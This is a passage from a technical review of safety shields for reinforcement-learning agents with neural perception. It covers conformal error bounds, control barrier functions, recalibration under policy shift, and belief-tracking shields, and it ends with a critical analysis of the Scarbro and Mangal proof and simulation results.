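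Both papers therefore assume that the calibration runs and later runs use the same controller. Waite and colleagues leave handling data from a different controller to future work. Their method suits a trained policy that will not change again, and adding a shield after calibration would count as a change.

### Bounds for a whole run

A control barrier function turns an error bound into a restriction on the agent's actions. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The controller may choose only actions for which

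dh/dt ≥ −c · h,

where c is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall, and the condition limits the robot's speed to c times that distance. With c = 0.5 per second and a distance of 10 metres, the limit is 5 metres per second. If the 10 metres is a camera estimate that may be wrong by up to 2 metres, the robot has to keep to 4 metres per second, the limit for a wall 8 metres away.

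In 2021, Dean, Taylor and colleagues built a known bound on perception error into the safety condition of a control barrier function and called the result a measurement-robust control barrier function. Such a bound is hard to establish for a neural network, but in 2023 Shuo Yang, Pappas and colleagues used conformal prediction to obtain one from data.

A bound of this kind can cover a whole run if each calibration score is the largest error in one run. The controller then keeps the system safe throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the runs are exchangeable and an action that satisfies the condition is always available. This also takes fewer calibration runs than bounding each step separately. For a 30-step run with α = 0.05, a union bound limits the miscoverage at each step to 0.05/30, which requires at least 599 calibration runs, while a bound on the largest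 error requires 19. However, one bad image determines the whole run's score.

Calibration and deployment runs are exchangeable only if they use the same controller, but that controller depends on the error bound that calibration produces. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can go wrong. Their example concerns errors in a motion model rather than in perception, but the error bound tightens the barrier condition in much the same way.

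In the example, a vehicle must keep its position x at or above zero. Its model has the controls reversed, so it predicts that a positive command increases x when it actually decreases x. During calibration, the vehicle applies a constant command of −0.3. This increases x, so every run is safe. The largest error in the predicted velocity is below 1.34 in 90% of the runs, so the engineers use 1.34 as the bound.

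The barrier condition now rejects the command of −0.3 because the model predicts that this command will decrease x. The condition substitutes a positive command of at least 0.84, which drives the vehicle out of the safe region. Every run becomes unsafe and has a model error above 1.34, so coverage falls from 90% to zero. The example shows that a correct calibration can provide no protection once the controller changes, although few engineers would deploy a model with reversed controls.

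### Reweighting old data and adapting online

If the engineers know how the visited states will change, they can correct for it in advance by reweighting the calibration images. In the two-state example, the shielded aircraft visits the edge five times as often as before, so each edge image should count five times as much and each centre image 0.56 times as much. The weighted quantile of the scores then gives a valid bound for the shielded aircraft.

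Outside such small examples, the weights are hard to calculate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this as a major obstacle to using weighted methods in practice, especially with high-dimensional data. The weights can also become extreme. Suppose the calibration runs chose among three commands at random at each step, and the new policy is deterministic. A 30-step calibration run would match the new policy throughout with probability 1 in 3³⁰, or about 1 in 200 trillion. The calibration data would almost certainly contain no such run, so reweighting would have no matching data to use.

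Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, avoids predicting the shift and reacts to errors as they occur. It replaces the fixed α with a value α_t that changes after each step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η · (α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true state and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers α_t and makes the next sets larger. A correct set raises α_t slightly, so later sets can shrink.

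This controls the long-run error rate whatever the policy does. If α_t falls to zero, the set contains every state and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t reaches one, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It can therefore never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(1 + η) / (η · T).

With η = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.10 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

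The method does not require exchangeability, so it works for an agent that is still learning. But the guarantee does not limit when the misses occur. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, an aircraft that enters an unfamiliar part of the taxiway could receive six wrong sets in a row before the sets expand to include every state. It might leave the taxiway in that time, and if it stayed on, the full sets might leave it stuck. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally do not provide a probabilistic guarantee of safety.

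Adaptive inference also requires checking whether each set contained the true state. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check a second later. But a perception network estimates the present state, and waiting does not reveal whether the estimate was right. The agent needs another source of information, such as precise satellite positioning. If that source is always available and reliable, the shield could use it directly. Adaptive inference is therefore most useful on a test track or in a simulator, where the true state is known and mistakes do little harm.

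### Recalibrating after each change

The remaining option, which Scarbro and colleagues propose for their conformal shield, is to collect new data with the shielded policy, recalculate the bound, update the shield and repeat. This process is not guaranteed to converge. Suppose a robot's perception error is at most 0.2 metres in the middle of a corridor and 1 metre near the walls. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot uses the whole corridor, so recalibration gives a margin of 1 metre. The robot then keeps to the middle, so recalibration gives 0.2 metres again. The margin alternates between these values forever, and whenever it is 0.2 metres, it is too small for the errors near the walls.

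*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for a car among pedestrians whose reactions to it are uncertain. Their 2026 paper applies the same method to errors in a model of motion. In each episode, the method runs the current policy many times, calculates a conformal bound q on the largest error in a run, and adds an allowance for how much the error could grow when the policy changes.

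Let m be the current margin and m′ the next one. The method requires a number κ such that changing the margin from m to m′ increases the largest error in a run by at most κ · |m′ − m|. The next margin is the smallest one that satisfies

m′ ≥ q + κ · |m′ − m|.

When q is smaller than m and κ is below 1, the solution is

m′ = (q + κ · m) / (1 + κ).

If m = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.3, the new margin is 1.23 metres. Ordinary recalibration would reduce it to 1 metre at once, without allowing for the new behaviour that the smaller margin makes possible.

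The next policy stays within its margin for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α, and this bound holds with confidence 1 − δ over the data from one episode. The guarantee therefore applies while the agent's policy is still changing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues contrast this with earlier iterative work on robots in crowds, whose guarantee applies only once the process has converged.

They also prove that the margin converges to a value that exactly matches the errors it causes if κ is less than 1/3 and the amount of data per episode grows. If the amount of data stays fixed, the margin remains within C/(1 − 3κ) of that value, where C bounds the error in estimating q. With κ = 0.3, this distance is ten times C, so the margin may not get close to that value even when κ is less than 1/3.

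The experiments suggest that the extra allowance is needed, but also show that poor coverage does not always lead to accidents. In the pedestrian simulation, coverage under ordinary recalibration was near zero in the early episodes and recovered once the margin stabilised, while coverage under a bound calibrated only once never recovered. In the 2026 paper, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a coverage target of 90%.

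| Method | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate without an allowance | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate with an allowance | 99.8% | 100% |

The new method's coverage is far above the target partly because its formula for q is very conservative. With 200 runs per episode, q is the third-highest score. For δ = 0.05, the formula needs at least 150 runs per episode when α = 0.1 and nearly 15,000 when α = 0.01. The sharper formula that Dixit and colleagues use would need only 299 when α = 0.01. The confidence level applies to each episode separately, so with δ = 0.05 the union bound gives no assurance that the guarantee holds in all of 20 episodes.

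κ is the greatest difficulty for a perception shield. It combines how strongly the policy responds to the margin with how strongly the errors respond to the policy. The theoretical limit on the second effect can grow exponentially with the length of the run. In a test with simulated quadcopters, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used κ = 0.6, which is outside the range where they prove convergence. The margin nevertheless fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five episodes, and no quadcopter collided.

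A shield that allows or forbids whole actions may have no finite κ. A tiny change in its threshold can make it forbid a left turn it previously allowed, and the aircraft then visits different states. A network's error can also jump when the camera moves slightly and a reflection comes into view. In the corridor example, the error jumps from 0.2 metres to 1 metre as soon as the robot enters the area near the walls. No one appears to have proved that recalibration settles for this kind of shield with a neural perception network.

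### When to freeze the policy

While a policy is still learning, the bound based on the worst view of each room offers the strongest protection because it never needs recalculating. Recalibration with an allowance can give a less restrictive bound if the policy changes smoothly and someone can establish κ. Regional bounds and ordinary run-level bounds need a fixed policy.

Even if the policy is frozen, putting a newly calculated error bound into the shield can change what the agent sees and make the bound invalid. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the error margin before they train the agent with the shield. They then freeze both the agent and the shield, and collect new runs to check whether the errors stay within the margin. If they do in all of 59 independent runs, the engineers can be 95% confident that the same will be true of at least 95% of future runs under the same conditions.

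If a run fails, developers can choose a larger margin and test again with new data, but each attempt gives them another chance to pass by luck. To allow for up to five attempts with the same overall confidence, they need 90 successful runs in a single attempt. Further training can change which states the agent visits, so it requires a new test even if it only makes the agent faster.

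## Shields that track beliefs under uncertain observation probabilities

One camera image often fits several states, but a sequence of images may fit only one. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a staircase just beyond cell 5. Cells 1, 4 and 5 have a door, while cells 2 and 3 have a plain wall. The camera detects a door, so the robot is in cell 1, 4 or 5, and moving right might send it down the stairs. It moves left instead (or stays put if it was already in cell 1), so it is now in cell 1, 3 or 4. If the camera then detects a plain wall, the robot must be in cell 3 and can safely move right.

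The conformal shield can't make this inference because it processes each image separately. A shield that tracks past actions and outputs can, and the simplest such shield records only which states are possible.

### Tracking the possible states

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe a shield of this kind. It tracks the belief support B, which is the set of states with a probability above zero. After action a and output o, the new support is

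B′ = all s′ with Z(o|s′) > 0 and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B.

The specification requires the agent to have zero probability of reaching an unsafe state and to reach a goal with probability one. A support is "winning" if some policy achieves both from it. The exact probabilities don't matter, because a disaster that is possible from a state remains possible when that state's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01. A solver finds winning supports before training, and the shield then allows an action only if every support that could follow is also winning.

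An agent that obeys this shield never reaches an unsafe state, however little it has learned. If it keeps trying every allowed action, it eventually reaches the goal, but this can take arbitrarily long. In six simulated grid worlds, an unshielded agent violated the specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while a shielded agent never did.

The designer needs only a list of the transitions that can happen, not their probabilities. If the specification includes a goal, the list must be exact, because the only route to the goal might use a listed transition that never occurs. If the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the list may include extra transitions, which make the shield more cautious but not less safe.

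The main computational problem is the number of supports. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 of them, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for a grid of 64 cells. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts and computes a shield for each. Each part's model also includes the states just across its boundary, so that the shield accounts for where the agent arrives when it leaves. The paper reports that this method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.

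### When almost any confusion is possible

Carr and colleagues don't require known transition probabilities, but they assume that the designer knows exactly which outputs each state can produce. This is reasonable for a simple sensor, but a test set can't establish it for a neural network. For example, TaxiNet never output heading 2 for the 2,101 test images with heading 1, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of that error extends to 0.18%. If the shield treats the error as impossible and it happens, the update removes the true state from the support. The shield then checks its actions against the wrong states, and the guarantee no longer holds.

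The designer could instead assume that any state may produce any output, but then the outputs never rule out any state. In the corridor, suppose the camera occasionally confuses doors with walls and each attempt to move left fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it was. The support starts with all five cells and never shrinks, because the robot might have started in cell 5 and failed to move every time. After five attempts, the probability of this is below 1 in 100,000 even without the camera's outputs, but the shield still forbids moving right.

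Uncertain motion can prevent the shield from guaranteeing safety even when perception makes no errors. In the taxiing model from the first section, every command has at least a 5% chance of producing an unwanted left turn. Whatever the commands, a sequence of these turns can make the aircraft fail, so no support is winning.

According to Scarbro and Mangal, the underlying weakness is that a support discards probabilities, so the shield treats a state with probability 0.49 exactly like one with probability 0.0001. In their own model of the taxiing aircraft, they found no winning support, so the shield blocked almost every run at the first step.

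### Checking every plausible belief

Scarbro and Mangal's shield uses observation probabilities without assuming that they are known exactly. Its model is an interval POMDP, in which transition probabilities are known but each observation probability is given as a Clopper–Pearson interval from Z⁻(o|s) to Z⁺(o|s). Different probabilities within these intervals lead to different beliefs, even for the same actions and observations. The shield therefore maintains a belief envelope, a set guaranteed to contain all of these beliefs.

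The shield also needs a perfect-perception shield, which can be of any kind. For a belief b and an action a, let

p(b, a) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s in which the perfect-perception shield allows a.

Let p(b, a) be the probability, according to belief b, that a shield given the true state would allow action a. Scarbro and Mangal's shield allows a if p(b, a) ≥ β for every belief b in the envelope.

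Suppose an aircraft is either left or right of the centreline, and the perfect-perception shield allows a right turn only from the left. After the aircraft's latest movement, the probability that it is on the left is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now outputs "left". It does so for 70–90% of images from the left and 20–40% of images from the right. The lowest possible probability of being on the left combines the lowest starting value with the rates least favourable to "left":

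0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538.

The highest combines the opposite extremes:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871.

The range of 0.4–0.6 has become 0.538–0.871. The shield therefore allows the right turn only if the threshold β is at most 0.538. Scarbro and Mangal tested nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and all except 0.50 would block this turn. If the perfect-perception shield allows a left turn only from the right, the probability that the turn is allowed may be as low as 0.129, so all nine thresholds block it too. If going straight is allowed on both sides, the probability that it is allowed is 1 for every belief, so the shield always permits it.

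More images can change the decision. If the aircraft stays on the same side and the network outputs "left" three more times, the lower end of the range rises to 0.862. The shield then allows the right turn at thresholds up to 0.85, although one image alone would not have been enough.

p(b, a) does not measure how dangerous a forbidden action is. With β = 0.95, the shield may allow an action when there is a 4% chance that it will cause disaster, but it blocks one when there is a 10% chance that its risk is only slightly above the limit λ. The expected risk, Σ b(s) · risk(s, a), would distinguish these cases. It is also linear in the belief, so the same method could calculate its worst case over the envelope.

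### Why the exact set is too complicated

With two states, the set of possible beliefs is a range with two ends, but with more states it is a shape with many corners, each corresponding to a different combination of extreme rates. A single belief over n states can produce up to 2ⁿ − 2 corners after one update, or 65,534 for 16 states. The number grows this quickly because the probability of any group of states is highest when the rates for that group are at their upper ends and all the others are at their lower ends, and each group gives a different corner. Each corner can produce more corners at the next step, so Scarbro and Mangal conclude that exact tracking is impractical while the agent is running.

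They also argue that normalising the beliefs can make the set non-convex, so it no longer contains every mixture of its members. This can't happen in the model their shield uses, where the rates may take any values in their intervals at each step, because the possible weights before normalisation form a convex set and dividing each point by its own total preserves convexity. The obstacle for their shield is instead the number of corners the set has. The set can become non-convex if the rates are unknown but fixed for the whole run, because the same rate then affects several updates.

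### Carrying the envelope through an update

The shield replaces the exact set with a simpler one that contains it. It computes this simpler set with linear programming, a standard way to maximize or minimize a linear function under linear constraints. Each update has four steps.

It begins with the dynamics. For a belief b in the old envelope, the probability of each state after action a, but before the new image, is

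y(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

The transition probabilities are known, so this is already linear.

The observation then multiplies y(s) by a rate w(s), which can be anywhere from Z⁻(o|s) to Z⁺(o|s), to give the weight u(s) = w(s) · y(s). This product is not linear because both factors are unknown. A McCormick relaxation replaces it with four linear inequalities. If y is between y⁻ and y⁺, and w is between w⁻ and w⁺, then

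u ≥ y⁻w + w⁻y − y⁻w⁻,

u ≥ y⁺w + w⁺y − y⁺w⁺,

u ≤ y⁺w + w⁻y − y⁺w⁻,

u ≤ y⁻w + w⁺y − y⁻w⁺.

Each inequality comes from multiplying two quantities that can't be negative. The first, for example, comes from expanding (y − y⁻)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0. In the two-state example, if the probability of being on the left is y = 0.5 and the rate is w = 0.8, the true weight is 0.40, but the inequalities allow any value from 0.39 to 0.41.

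This imprecision does not change the envelope. The rate can take any value from 0.7 to 0.9, so when y = 0.5, the weight could already be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, and the inequalities allow nothing outside that range. The simpler constraint Z⁻(o|s) · y(s) ≤ u(s) ≤ Z⁺(o|s) · y(s) would give the same set of beliefs with fewer variables.

Next, the weights have to be divided by their sum N to turn them into probabilities. The Charnes–Cooper transformation makes this division linear by multiplying every variable by t = 1/N. The new belief is b′(s) = t · u(s), and its probabilities must add up to one. The old constraints remain linear in the new variables. For example, y(left) ≤ 0.6 becomes

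t · y(left) ≤ 0.6 · t,

where the software treats t · y(left) and t as two separate variables. This step is exact. In the two-state example, the highest probability of being on the left occurs when t = 1.613 and t · y(left) = 0.968. The result is b′(left) = 0.9 × 0.968 = 0.871, as before.

The final step, template projection, prevents the number of corners from growing. The designer chooses a fixed list of linear formulas, called a template, and the software finds the most extreme value of each over all the beliefs that could result from the update. Scarbro and Mangal use the simplest template, which records the lowest and highest probability of each state. With 16 states, this takes 32 linear programs per step, each with roughly 64 to 80 variables. The new envelope contains every belief that satisfies all 32 limits, and the process repeats at the next step.

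To decide whether to allow an action, the shield solves one more linear program, which finds the lowest value of p(b, a) in the envelope.

### Where the envelope is too cautious

Template projection can add beliefs that no combination of rates would produce. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and its nose points inwards with an unknown probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which is the same on both sides. The four states (left-inwards, left-outwards, right-inwards and right-outwards) each have a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and the probabilities of the two left-hand states always add up to 0.5.

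The template limits each state's probability to between 0.1 and 0.4 but does not record that the left-hand states always total 0.5. The envelope therefore includes a belief that gives 0.1 to each left-hand state and 0.4 to each right-hand state. For an action that is safe only on the left, the shield calculates a worst-case safety probability of 0.2, although the true value is always 0.5. Adding the left-hand total to the template would fix this example. Scarbro and Mangal note that richer templates give tighter envelopes but take more computation.

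The envelope is also cautious because it lets the rates change at every step. Suppose the aircraft in the two-state example is equally likely to start on either side and stays there, and the network outputs "left" and then "right". If these are the only two outputs, a network that outputs "left" for 70% of images from the left must output "right" for the other 30%. The envelope instead combines the 70% rate of "left" at the first step with a 10% rate of "right" at the second, which would require a 90% rate of "left". The lowest probability of being on the left is then 0.18, compared with 0.27 if the rates stay fixed. The extra caution is useful if the rates vary within their intervals during a run, perhaps because the light is changing.

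In 200 simulated taxiing runs, Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope's lowest value of p(b, a) with the lowest value among a large sample of possible beliefs. When the rates could change at each step, the average difference was about 0.05, but the largest difference in each run averaged 0.44, which is enough to block an action that every sampled belief would allow. With fixed rates, the average difference was 0.06 and the largest difference in each run averaged 0.54. These differences may overstate the envelope's excess caution, because the samples can miss the worst possible belief.

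### The guarantee for a whole run

Scarbro and Mangal's main theorem uses the perfect-perception shield from the first section that keeps the system in a set C of safe states with probability at least γ at each step. The theorem states that, if the agent starts in C and always obeys the belief shield, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test images,

P(the run stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H.

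There are two probabilities because there are two sources of chance. The test images may be unrepresentative, so the intervals may miss the true rates. Even if the intervals are right, the agent may be unlucky during a particular run.

The proof first shows that if the true rates are in their intervals, the true belief is always in the envelope, because it starts there and each update keeps it there. The perfect-perception shield would therefore allow the agent's chosen action with probability at least β. If that shield would allow the action and the system is in C, the next state is in C with probability at least γ. Each step thus keeps the system in C with probability at least βγ. Multiplying over H steps gives the bound (βγ)^H, which is about 0.13 for β = γ = 0.95 and H = 20.

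The theorem holds for any policy that obeys the shield, including one that is still learning. Unlike ordinary conformal bounds, the intervals stay valid after a closed-loop shift, as long as the error rate is constant within each state.

The proof requires the intervals to hold at every step, whatever happened before. If a network repeats its mistakes on similar images, the probability of a second error, given the first, may be far above the upper limit Z⁺(o|s), even if that limit is correct for images chosen at random. The envelope could then exclude the true belief.

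### A gap in the proof

The proof multiplies the probabilities for successive steps, so each must be conditional on the system having stayed in C so far. But the shield ensures the probability β conditional only on the actions and outputs, which may leave a substantial chance that the system has already left C. The proof uses β without correcting for this difference.

Suppose β = 0.9 and the belief gives a 50% chance that the aircraft has left C. The perfect-perception shield allows a certain command in all of the states outside C, perhaps because it would bring the aircraft back. In the states inside C, it allows the command only 80% of the time. Overall, the probability is

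0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9,

so the belief shield allows the command. But if the aircraft is still in C, the probability that the command is acceptable is only 0.8.

This can break the bound in an extreme case. Let β = γ = 0.5, and suppose the first action leaves the aircraft in C with probability 0.5. The network's output gives no information about where the aircraft is. The second command brings the aircraft back if it has left C and takes it out otherwise. The shield allows this command because it is acceptable with probability 0.5. No run stays in C for both steps, but the theorem's lower bound on the probability of doing so is (0.25)², or 0.0625.

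When β and γ are close to 1, the error is small at first and grows as it becomes more likely that the system has left C. The error disappears if the perfect-perception shield allows no actions outside C and the system never returns to C after leaving. Then only runs that have always stayed in C contribute to p(b, a). Given that the system is still in C, the probability that the action is acceptable equals p(b, a) divided by the probability of being in C, so it can't be lower than β.

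Both conditions hold if C contains every state except a failure state that ends the run. If C is smaller, the designer can add a flag to each state that shows whether the run has ever left C, and count only the unflagged states when calculating p(b, a). This doubles the number of states.

### Stuck runs

The theorem assumes that the agent chooses an allowed action at every step, so it does not cover runs in which the shield allows none. The proof can include these runs if getting stuck counts as a safe ending. The bound then limits the probability of leaving C before the run finishes or gets stuck, but not the probability of getting stuck, so a shield that blocked every action from the start would satisfy it.

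This interpretation makes sense for a robot that can stop and wait, but not for the taxiing aircraft, which keeps rolling whatever the command. For such a system, the designer needs a backup controller and a separate argument that the backup is safe from any state in which the shield might leave the agent stuck. In their experiments, Scarbro and Mangal count stuck runs separately from safe and failed runs, and on one benchmark the envelope shield got stuck in most runs.

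### How confident the intervals are

The guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ only if the designer divides δ among all the intervals, and the taxiing model has 256 of them. Scarbro and Mangal do this in their theory, but it is less clear whether they do it in their experiments. When they test how the intervals affect the shield, they vary the "significance level" from 0.01 to 0.30 and say only that it controls the intervals' width.

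If each of the 256 intervals had an error probability of 0.05, the union bound on the probability that at least one was wrong would be 256 × 0.05 = 12.8. Even an error probability of 0.01 per interval would give 2.56. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so neither bound provides any confidence that every interval is correct. The intervals might still all be correct, since Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary, but the theorem would no longer establish this.

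The difference also affects how often the shield blocks actions. For a confusion that never occurs in 100 test images, allowing an error probability of 0.05 for each interval would lower the upper limit from the 8.8% calculated earlier to 3.6%. A shield built from these narrower intervals would be more permissive, but it would lack the guarantee.

The simulator draws the network's errors from rates inside the intervals, so the experiments test how the shield performs when the intervals contain the true rates, but can't establish whether they do.

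### Cheaper versions

The envelope shield is slow because it solves dozens of linear programs at every step, and Scarbro and Mangal could not run it on their two largest benchmarks. They therefore also tested two simpler shields that track beliefs.

The single-belief shield replaces each interval with a point estimate and applies the ordinary Bayes update. It allows an action if p(b, a) ≥ β for the resulting belief. This takes very little computation and still uses the whole history, but it ignores the possibility that the estimates are wrong. In the two-state example, using the middle of each range gives

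0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

The single-belief shield would therefore allow the right turn at thresholds of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, while the envelope shield would block it at all three. The argument for the (βγ)^H bound would also apply to the single-belief shield if its point estimates were exactly right. Because they are estimated from a finite test set, the shield has no such guarantee.

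The forward-sampling shield tracks up to 500 beliefs. At each step, it draws 100 sets of observation rates from the intervals and updates every belief with every set, which produces up to 50,000 candidates. It keeps the candidates that give each state its lowest and highest probability, then fills the remaining places at random. It allows an action if p(b, a) ≥ β for every belief it kept.

Every sampled belief is possible, so this shield avoids the excess caution that template projection causes. But it may miss the worst beliefs. With 16 states, the worst belief may require all 16 rates to be close to particular ends of their intervals. If the rates were drawn uniformly and independently, the probability that all 16 fell within the worst tenth of their intervals would be 10⁻¹⁶. Keeping the extreme candidates at each step helps the sample spread out over time but does not ensure that it reaches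 the worst case.

The envelope may contain impossible beliefs, which can only make the shield block more actions, whereas the sample may omit possible beliefs, which can make the shield allow an action that it should block. Raising β makes the sampling shield stricter but does not restore the guarantee, because nothing limits how much lower p(b, a) might be for a belief that the sample missed.

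## Measured failures, stuck runs and running times

A shield can reduce failures by steering the agent towards better actions, or merely by leaving it stuck before it can fail. Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields in simulation and counted failed and stuck runs separately. They tested the envelope shield, its single-belief and forward-sampling versions, and the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues. The fifth was a memoryless shield, which applies the same kind of threshold β but estimates the state from the network's latest output alone.

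### How the test worked

The shields were tested on four benchmarks. TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft, has 16 states, 16 possible outputs and runs of 20 steps. Its error rates come from the real images that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed. Obstacle, in which an agent crosses a maze of traps, has 50 states but only three outputs, and a run lasts 25 steps. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole for 15 steps, has 82 states and 82 outputs. In Refuel, a rover has 30 steps to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. Carr and colleagues' original version has 270 states, and Scarbro and Mangal modified it so that the outputs hide the variables that show whether danger is close.

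A neural network trained by Q-learning controlled the agent, using the last ten outputs and actions. It earned 10 points for completing a run and 0.1 for each step survived, and lost 10 for failing. It trained without a shield, so it could not learn to avoid situations where the shield allows no action. When a shield blocked its choice during the test, a random allowed action replaced it. A controller that trained with the shield, or used its own second choice when blocked, might have done better.

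In the main test, the simulator drew new error rates from the intervals at every step. In an adversarial test, an optimiser searched for one fixed set of rates that made as many runs as possible fail or get stuck. The search was small, with at most ten rounds of ten candidates and five runs per candidate. Where possible, it targeted the envelope shield, and the other shields were then tested with the same rates. On TaxiNet with β = 0.95, 61.5% of the envelope shield's runs failed or got stuck with the adversarial rates, compared with 60.5% with random ones, so the adversarial results are not a reliable guide to the worst case.

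Each setting had 200 runs, so a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine thresholds and reported each shield's results at the threshold with the fewest failures and at the one with the most completed runs. They picked these thresholds using the same runs they report, so some of the best results are probably partly due to luck.

### Results on the four benchmarks

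The table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, in that order, with random error rates.

| Benchmark | Shield | At the fewest failures | At the most completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| | Forward-sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 39 / 1 / 60 |
| | Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 36 / 1 / 63 |
| | Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 64 / 0 / 36 |
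| | Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | (no threshold) |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 |
| | Forward-sampling | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 |
| | Single-belief | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 30 / 28 / 42 |
| | Memoryless | 1 / 99 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 |
| | Support-based | 1 / 99 / 0 | (no threshold) |
| CartPole | All except envelope | 0.5–1.5 / 0 / 98.5–99.5 | The same |
| Refuel | Forward-sampling | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
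| | Single-belief | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
| | Memoryless | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

On TaxiNet, the envelope shield's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than the single-belief shield's, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19 points. The adversarial test gave a similar gap (27% against 37.5%). The advantage depends on the threshold. The envelope shield's best result came at β = 0.90. At β = 0.95, which should be stricter, the envelope shield failed in 34% of runs and the single-belief shield in 35.5%. Across both thresholds, the rates are about 30% for the envelope shield and 36% for the single-belief shield, a difference that could be due to chance.

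Another TaxiNet test used adversarial rates and varied the width of the intervals. With β = 0.90 and each shield at its best width, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 29.5%, a difference well within the noise. But the single-belief shield completed 70% of its runs and the envelope shield only 53.5%, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The envelope shield's advantage is clearer on Obstacle, where 5.5% of its runs failed, compared with 16% for the single-belief shield. Most of this reduction came from runs that got stuck and ended early. Among runs that did not get stuck, 11 of 39 failed with the envelope shield (28%) and 32 of 95 with the single-belief shield (34%). With adversarial rates, the overall failure rates were 7.5% and 12% respectively, a difference too small to be conclusive with 200 runs. The failure rates of the envelope and forward-sampling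 shields are also too close to distinguish on either benchmark, but only the envelope shield comes with a guarantee.

The support-based shield failed on TaxiNet because no set of possible states was winning, and it also failed on Obstacle. In the original version of Obstacle, however, Carr and colleagues found that an agent choosing randomly among the actions their shield allowed never crashed and reached the goal in about 47 steps on average. Whether the method works therefore depends on the details of the model.

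CartPole hardly tests the shields, because each perception output almost identifies the state. Every shield had between one and three failures in 200 runs, and none got stuck.

On Refuel, the memoryless shield completed 97% of its runs, far more than the shields that track beliefs. The outputs give so little information about the danger that even a careful belief often leaves no action above the threshold. The memoryless shield failed six times and the single-belief shield once, a difference that could be due to chance. With adversarial rates, they failed in 2% and 2.5% of runs, respectively. The memoryless shield's success may be largely due to the controller, which has its own memory and learned to avoid failure, as the shield was at its most lenient threshold, 0.50. The published results don't include an unshielded controller, so they can't show how much any of the shields helped.

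### The comparison with conformal shielding

The conformal shield needs prediction sets, which Scarbro and colleagues had produced only for their simulated robot. Scarbro and Mangal therefore ran a separate test in which every shield used perception data from that robot. The aircraft's dynamics and the controller stayed the same, but the network's errors differed, so these figures can't be combined with the TaxiNet results above.

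With 99.5% coverage and random error rates, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The envelope shield, at the threshold where it failed least, failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The difference in failures is larger than the noise, even though the published error margins for the belief-tracking shields correspond to about 100 runs rather than the stated 200. These results favour the conformal shield for a vehicle that can stop safely at any time. The conformal shield also needs no observation model.

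The conformal shield avoided failure mainly by blocking every action, which is the argument for the belief-tracking shields. It got stuck in 171 of its 200 runs, and 25 of the other 29 failed. Among the envelope shield's runs that did not get stuck, 59% failed. With coverage reduced to 95%, the conformal shield no longer got stuck, but it failed in 75% of runs and completed 25%. The single-belief shield completed 38%. Scarbro and Mangal say the conformal shield got stuck so often because it has no memory and treats likely and unlikely states equally.

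Scarbro and Mangal did not test whether the prediction sets kept their coverage under closed-loop shift. The adversarial version was also a weaker test of the conformal shield, because the optimiser altered the network's best guesses and affected the prediction sets only indirectly.

### Certified and measured safety

The envelope shield's guarantee for a whole run, (βγ)^H, becomes β^H here because γ = 1 in these models. For TaxiNet with β = 0.90 and H = 20, this guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.122. In the simulation with random error rates, the fraction of runs that did not fail was 0.745. This gap is expected because the guarantee must hold for the least safe policy the shield allows, while this controller had learned to act cautiously.

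The certificate is also a poor guide to which threshold works best. When β rose from 0.90 to 0.95, the certified probability nearly tripled to 0.358, but the measured share of runs without a failure fell from 0.745 to 0.660. Certifying 0.745 would require a β of about 0.985, which is stricter than any threshold tested.

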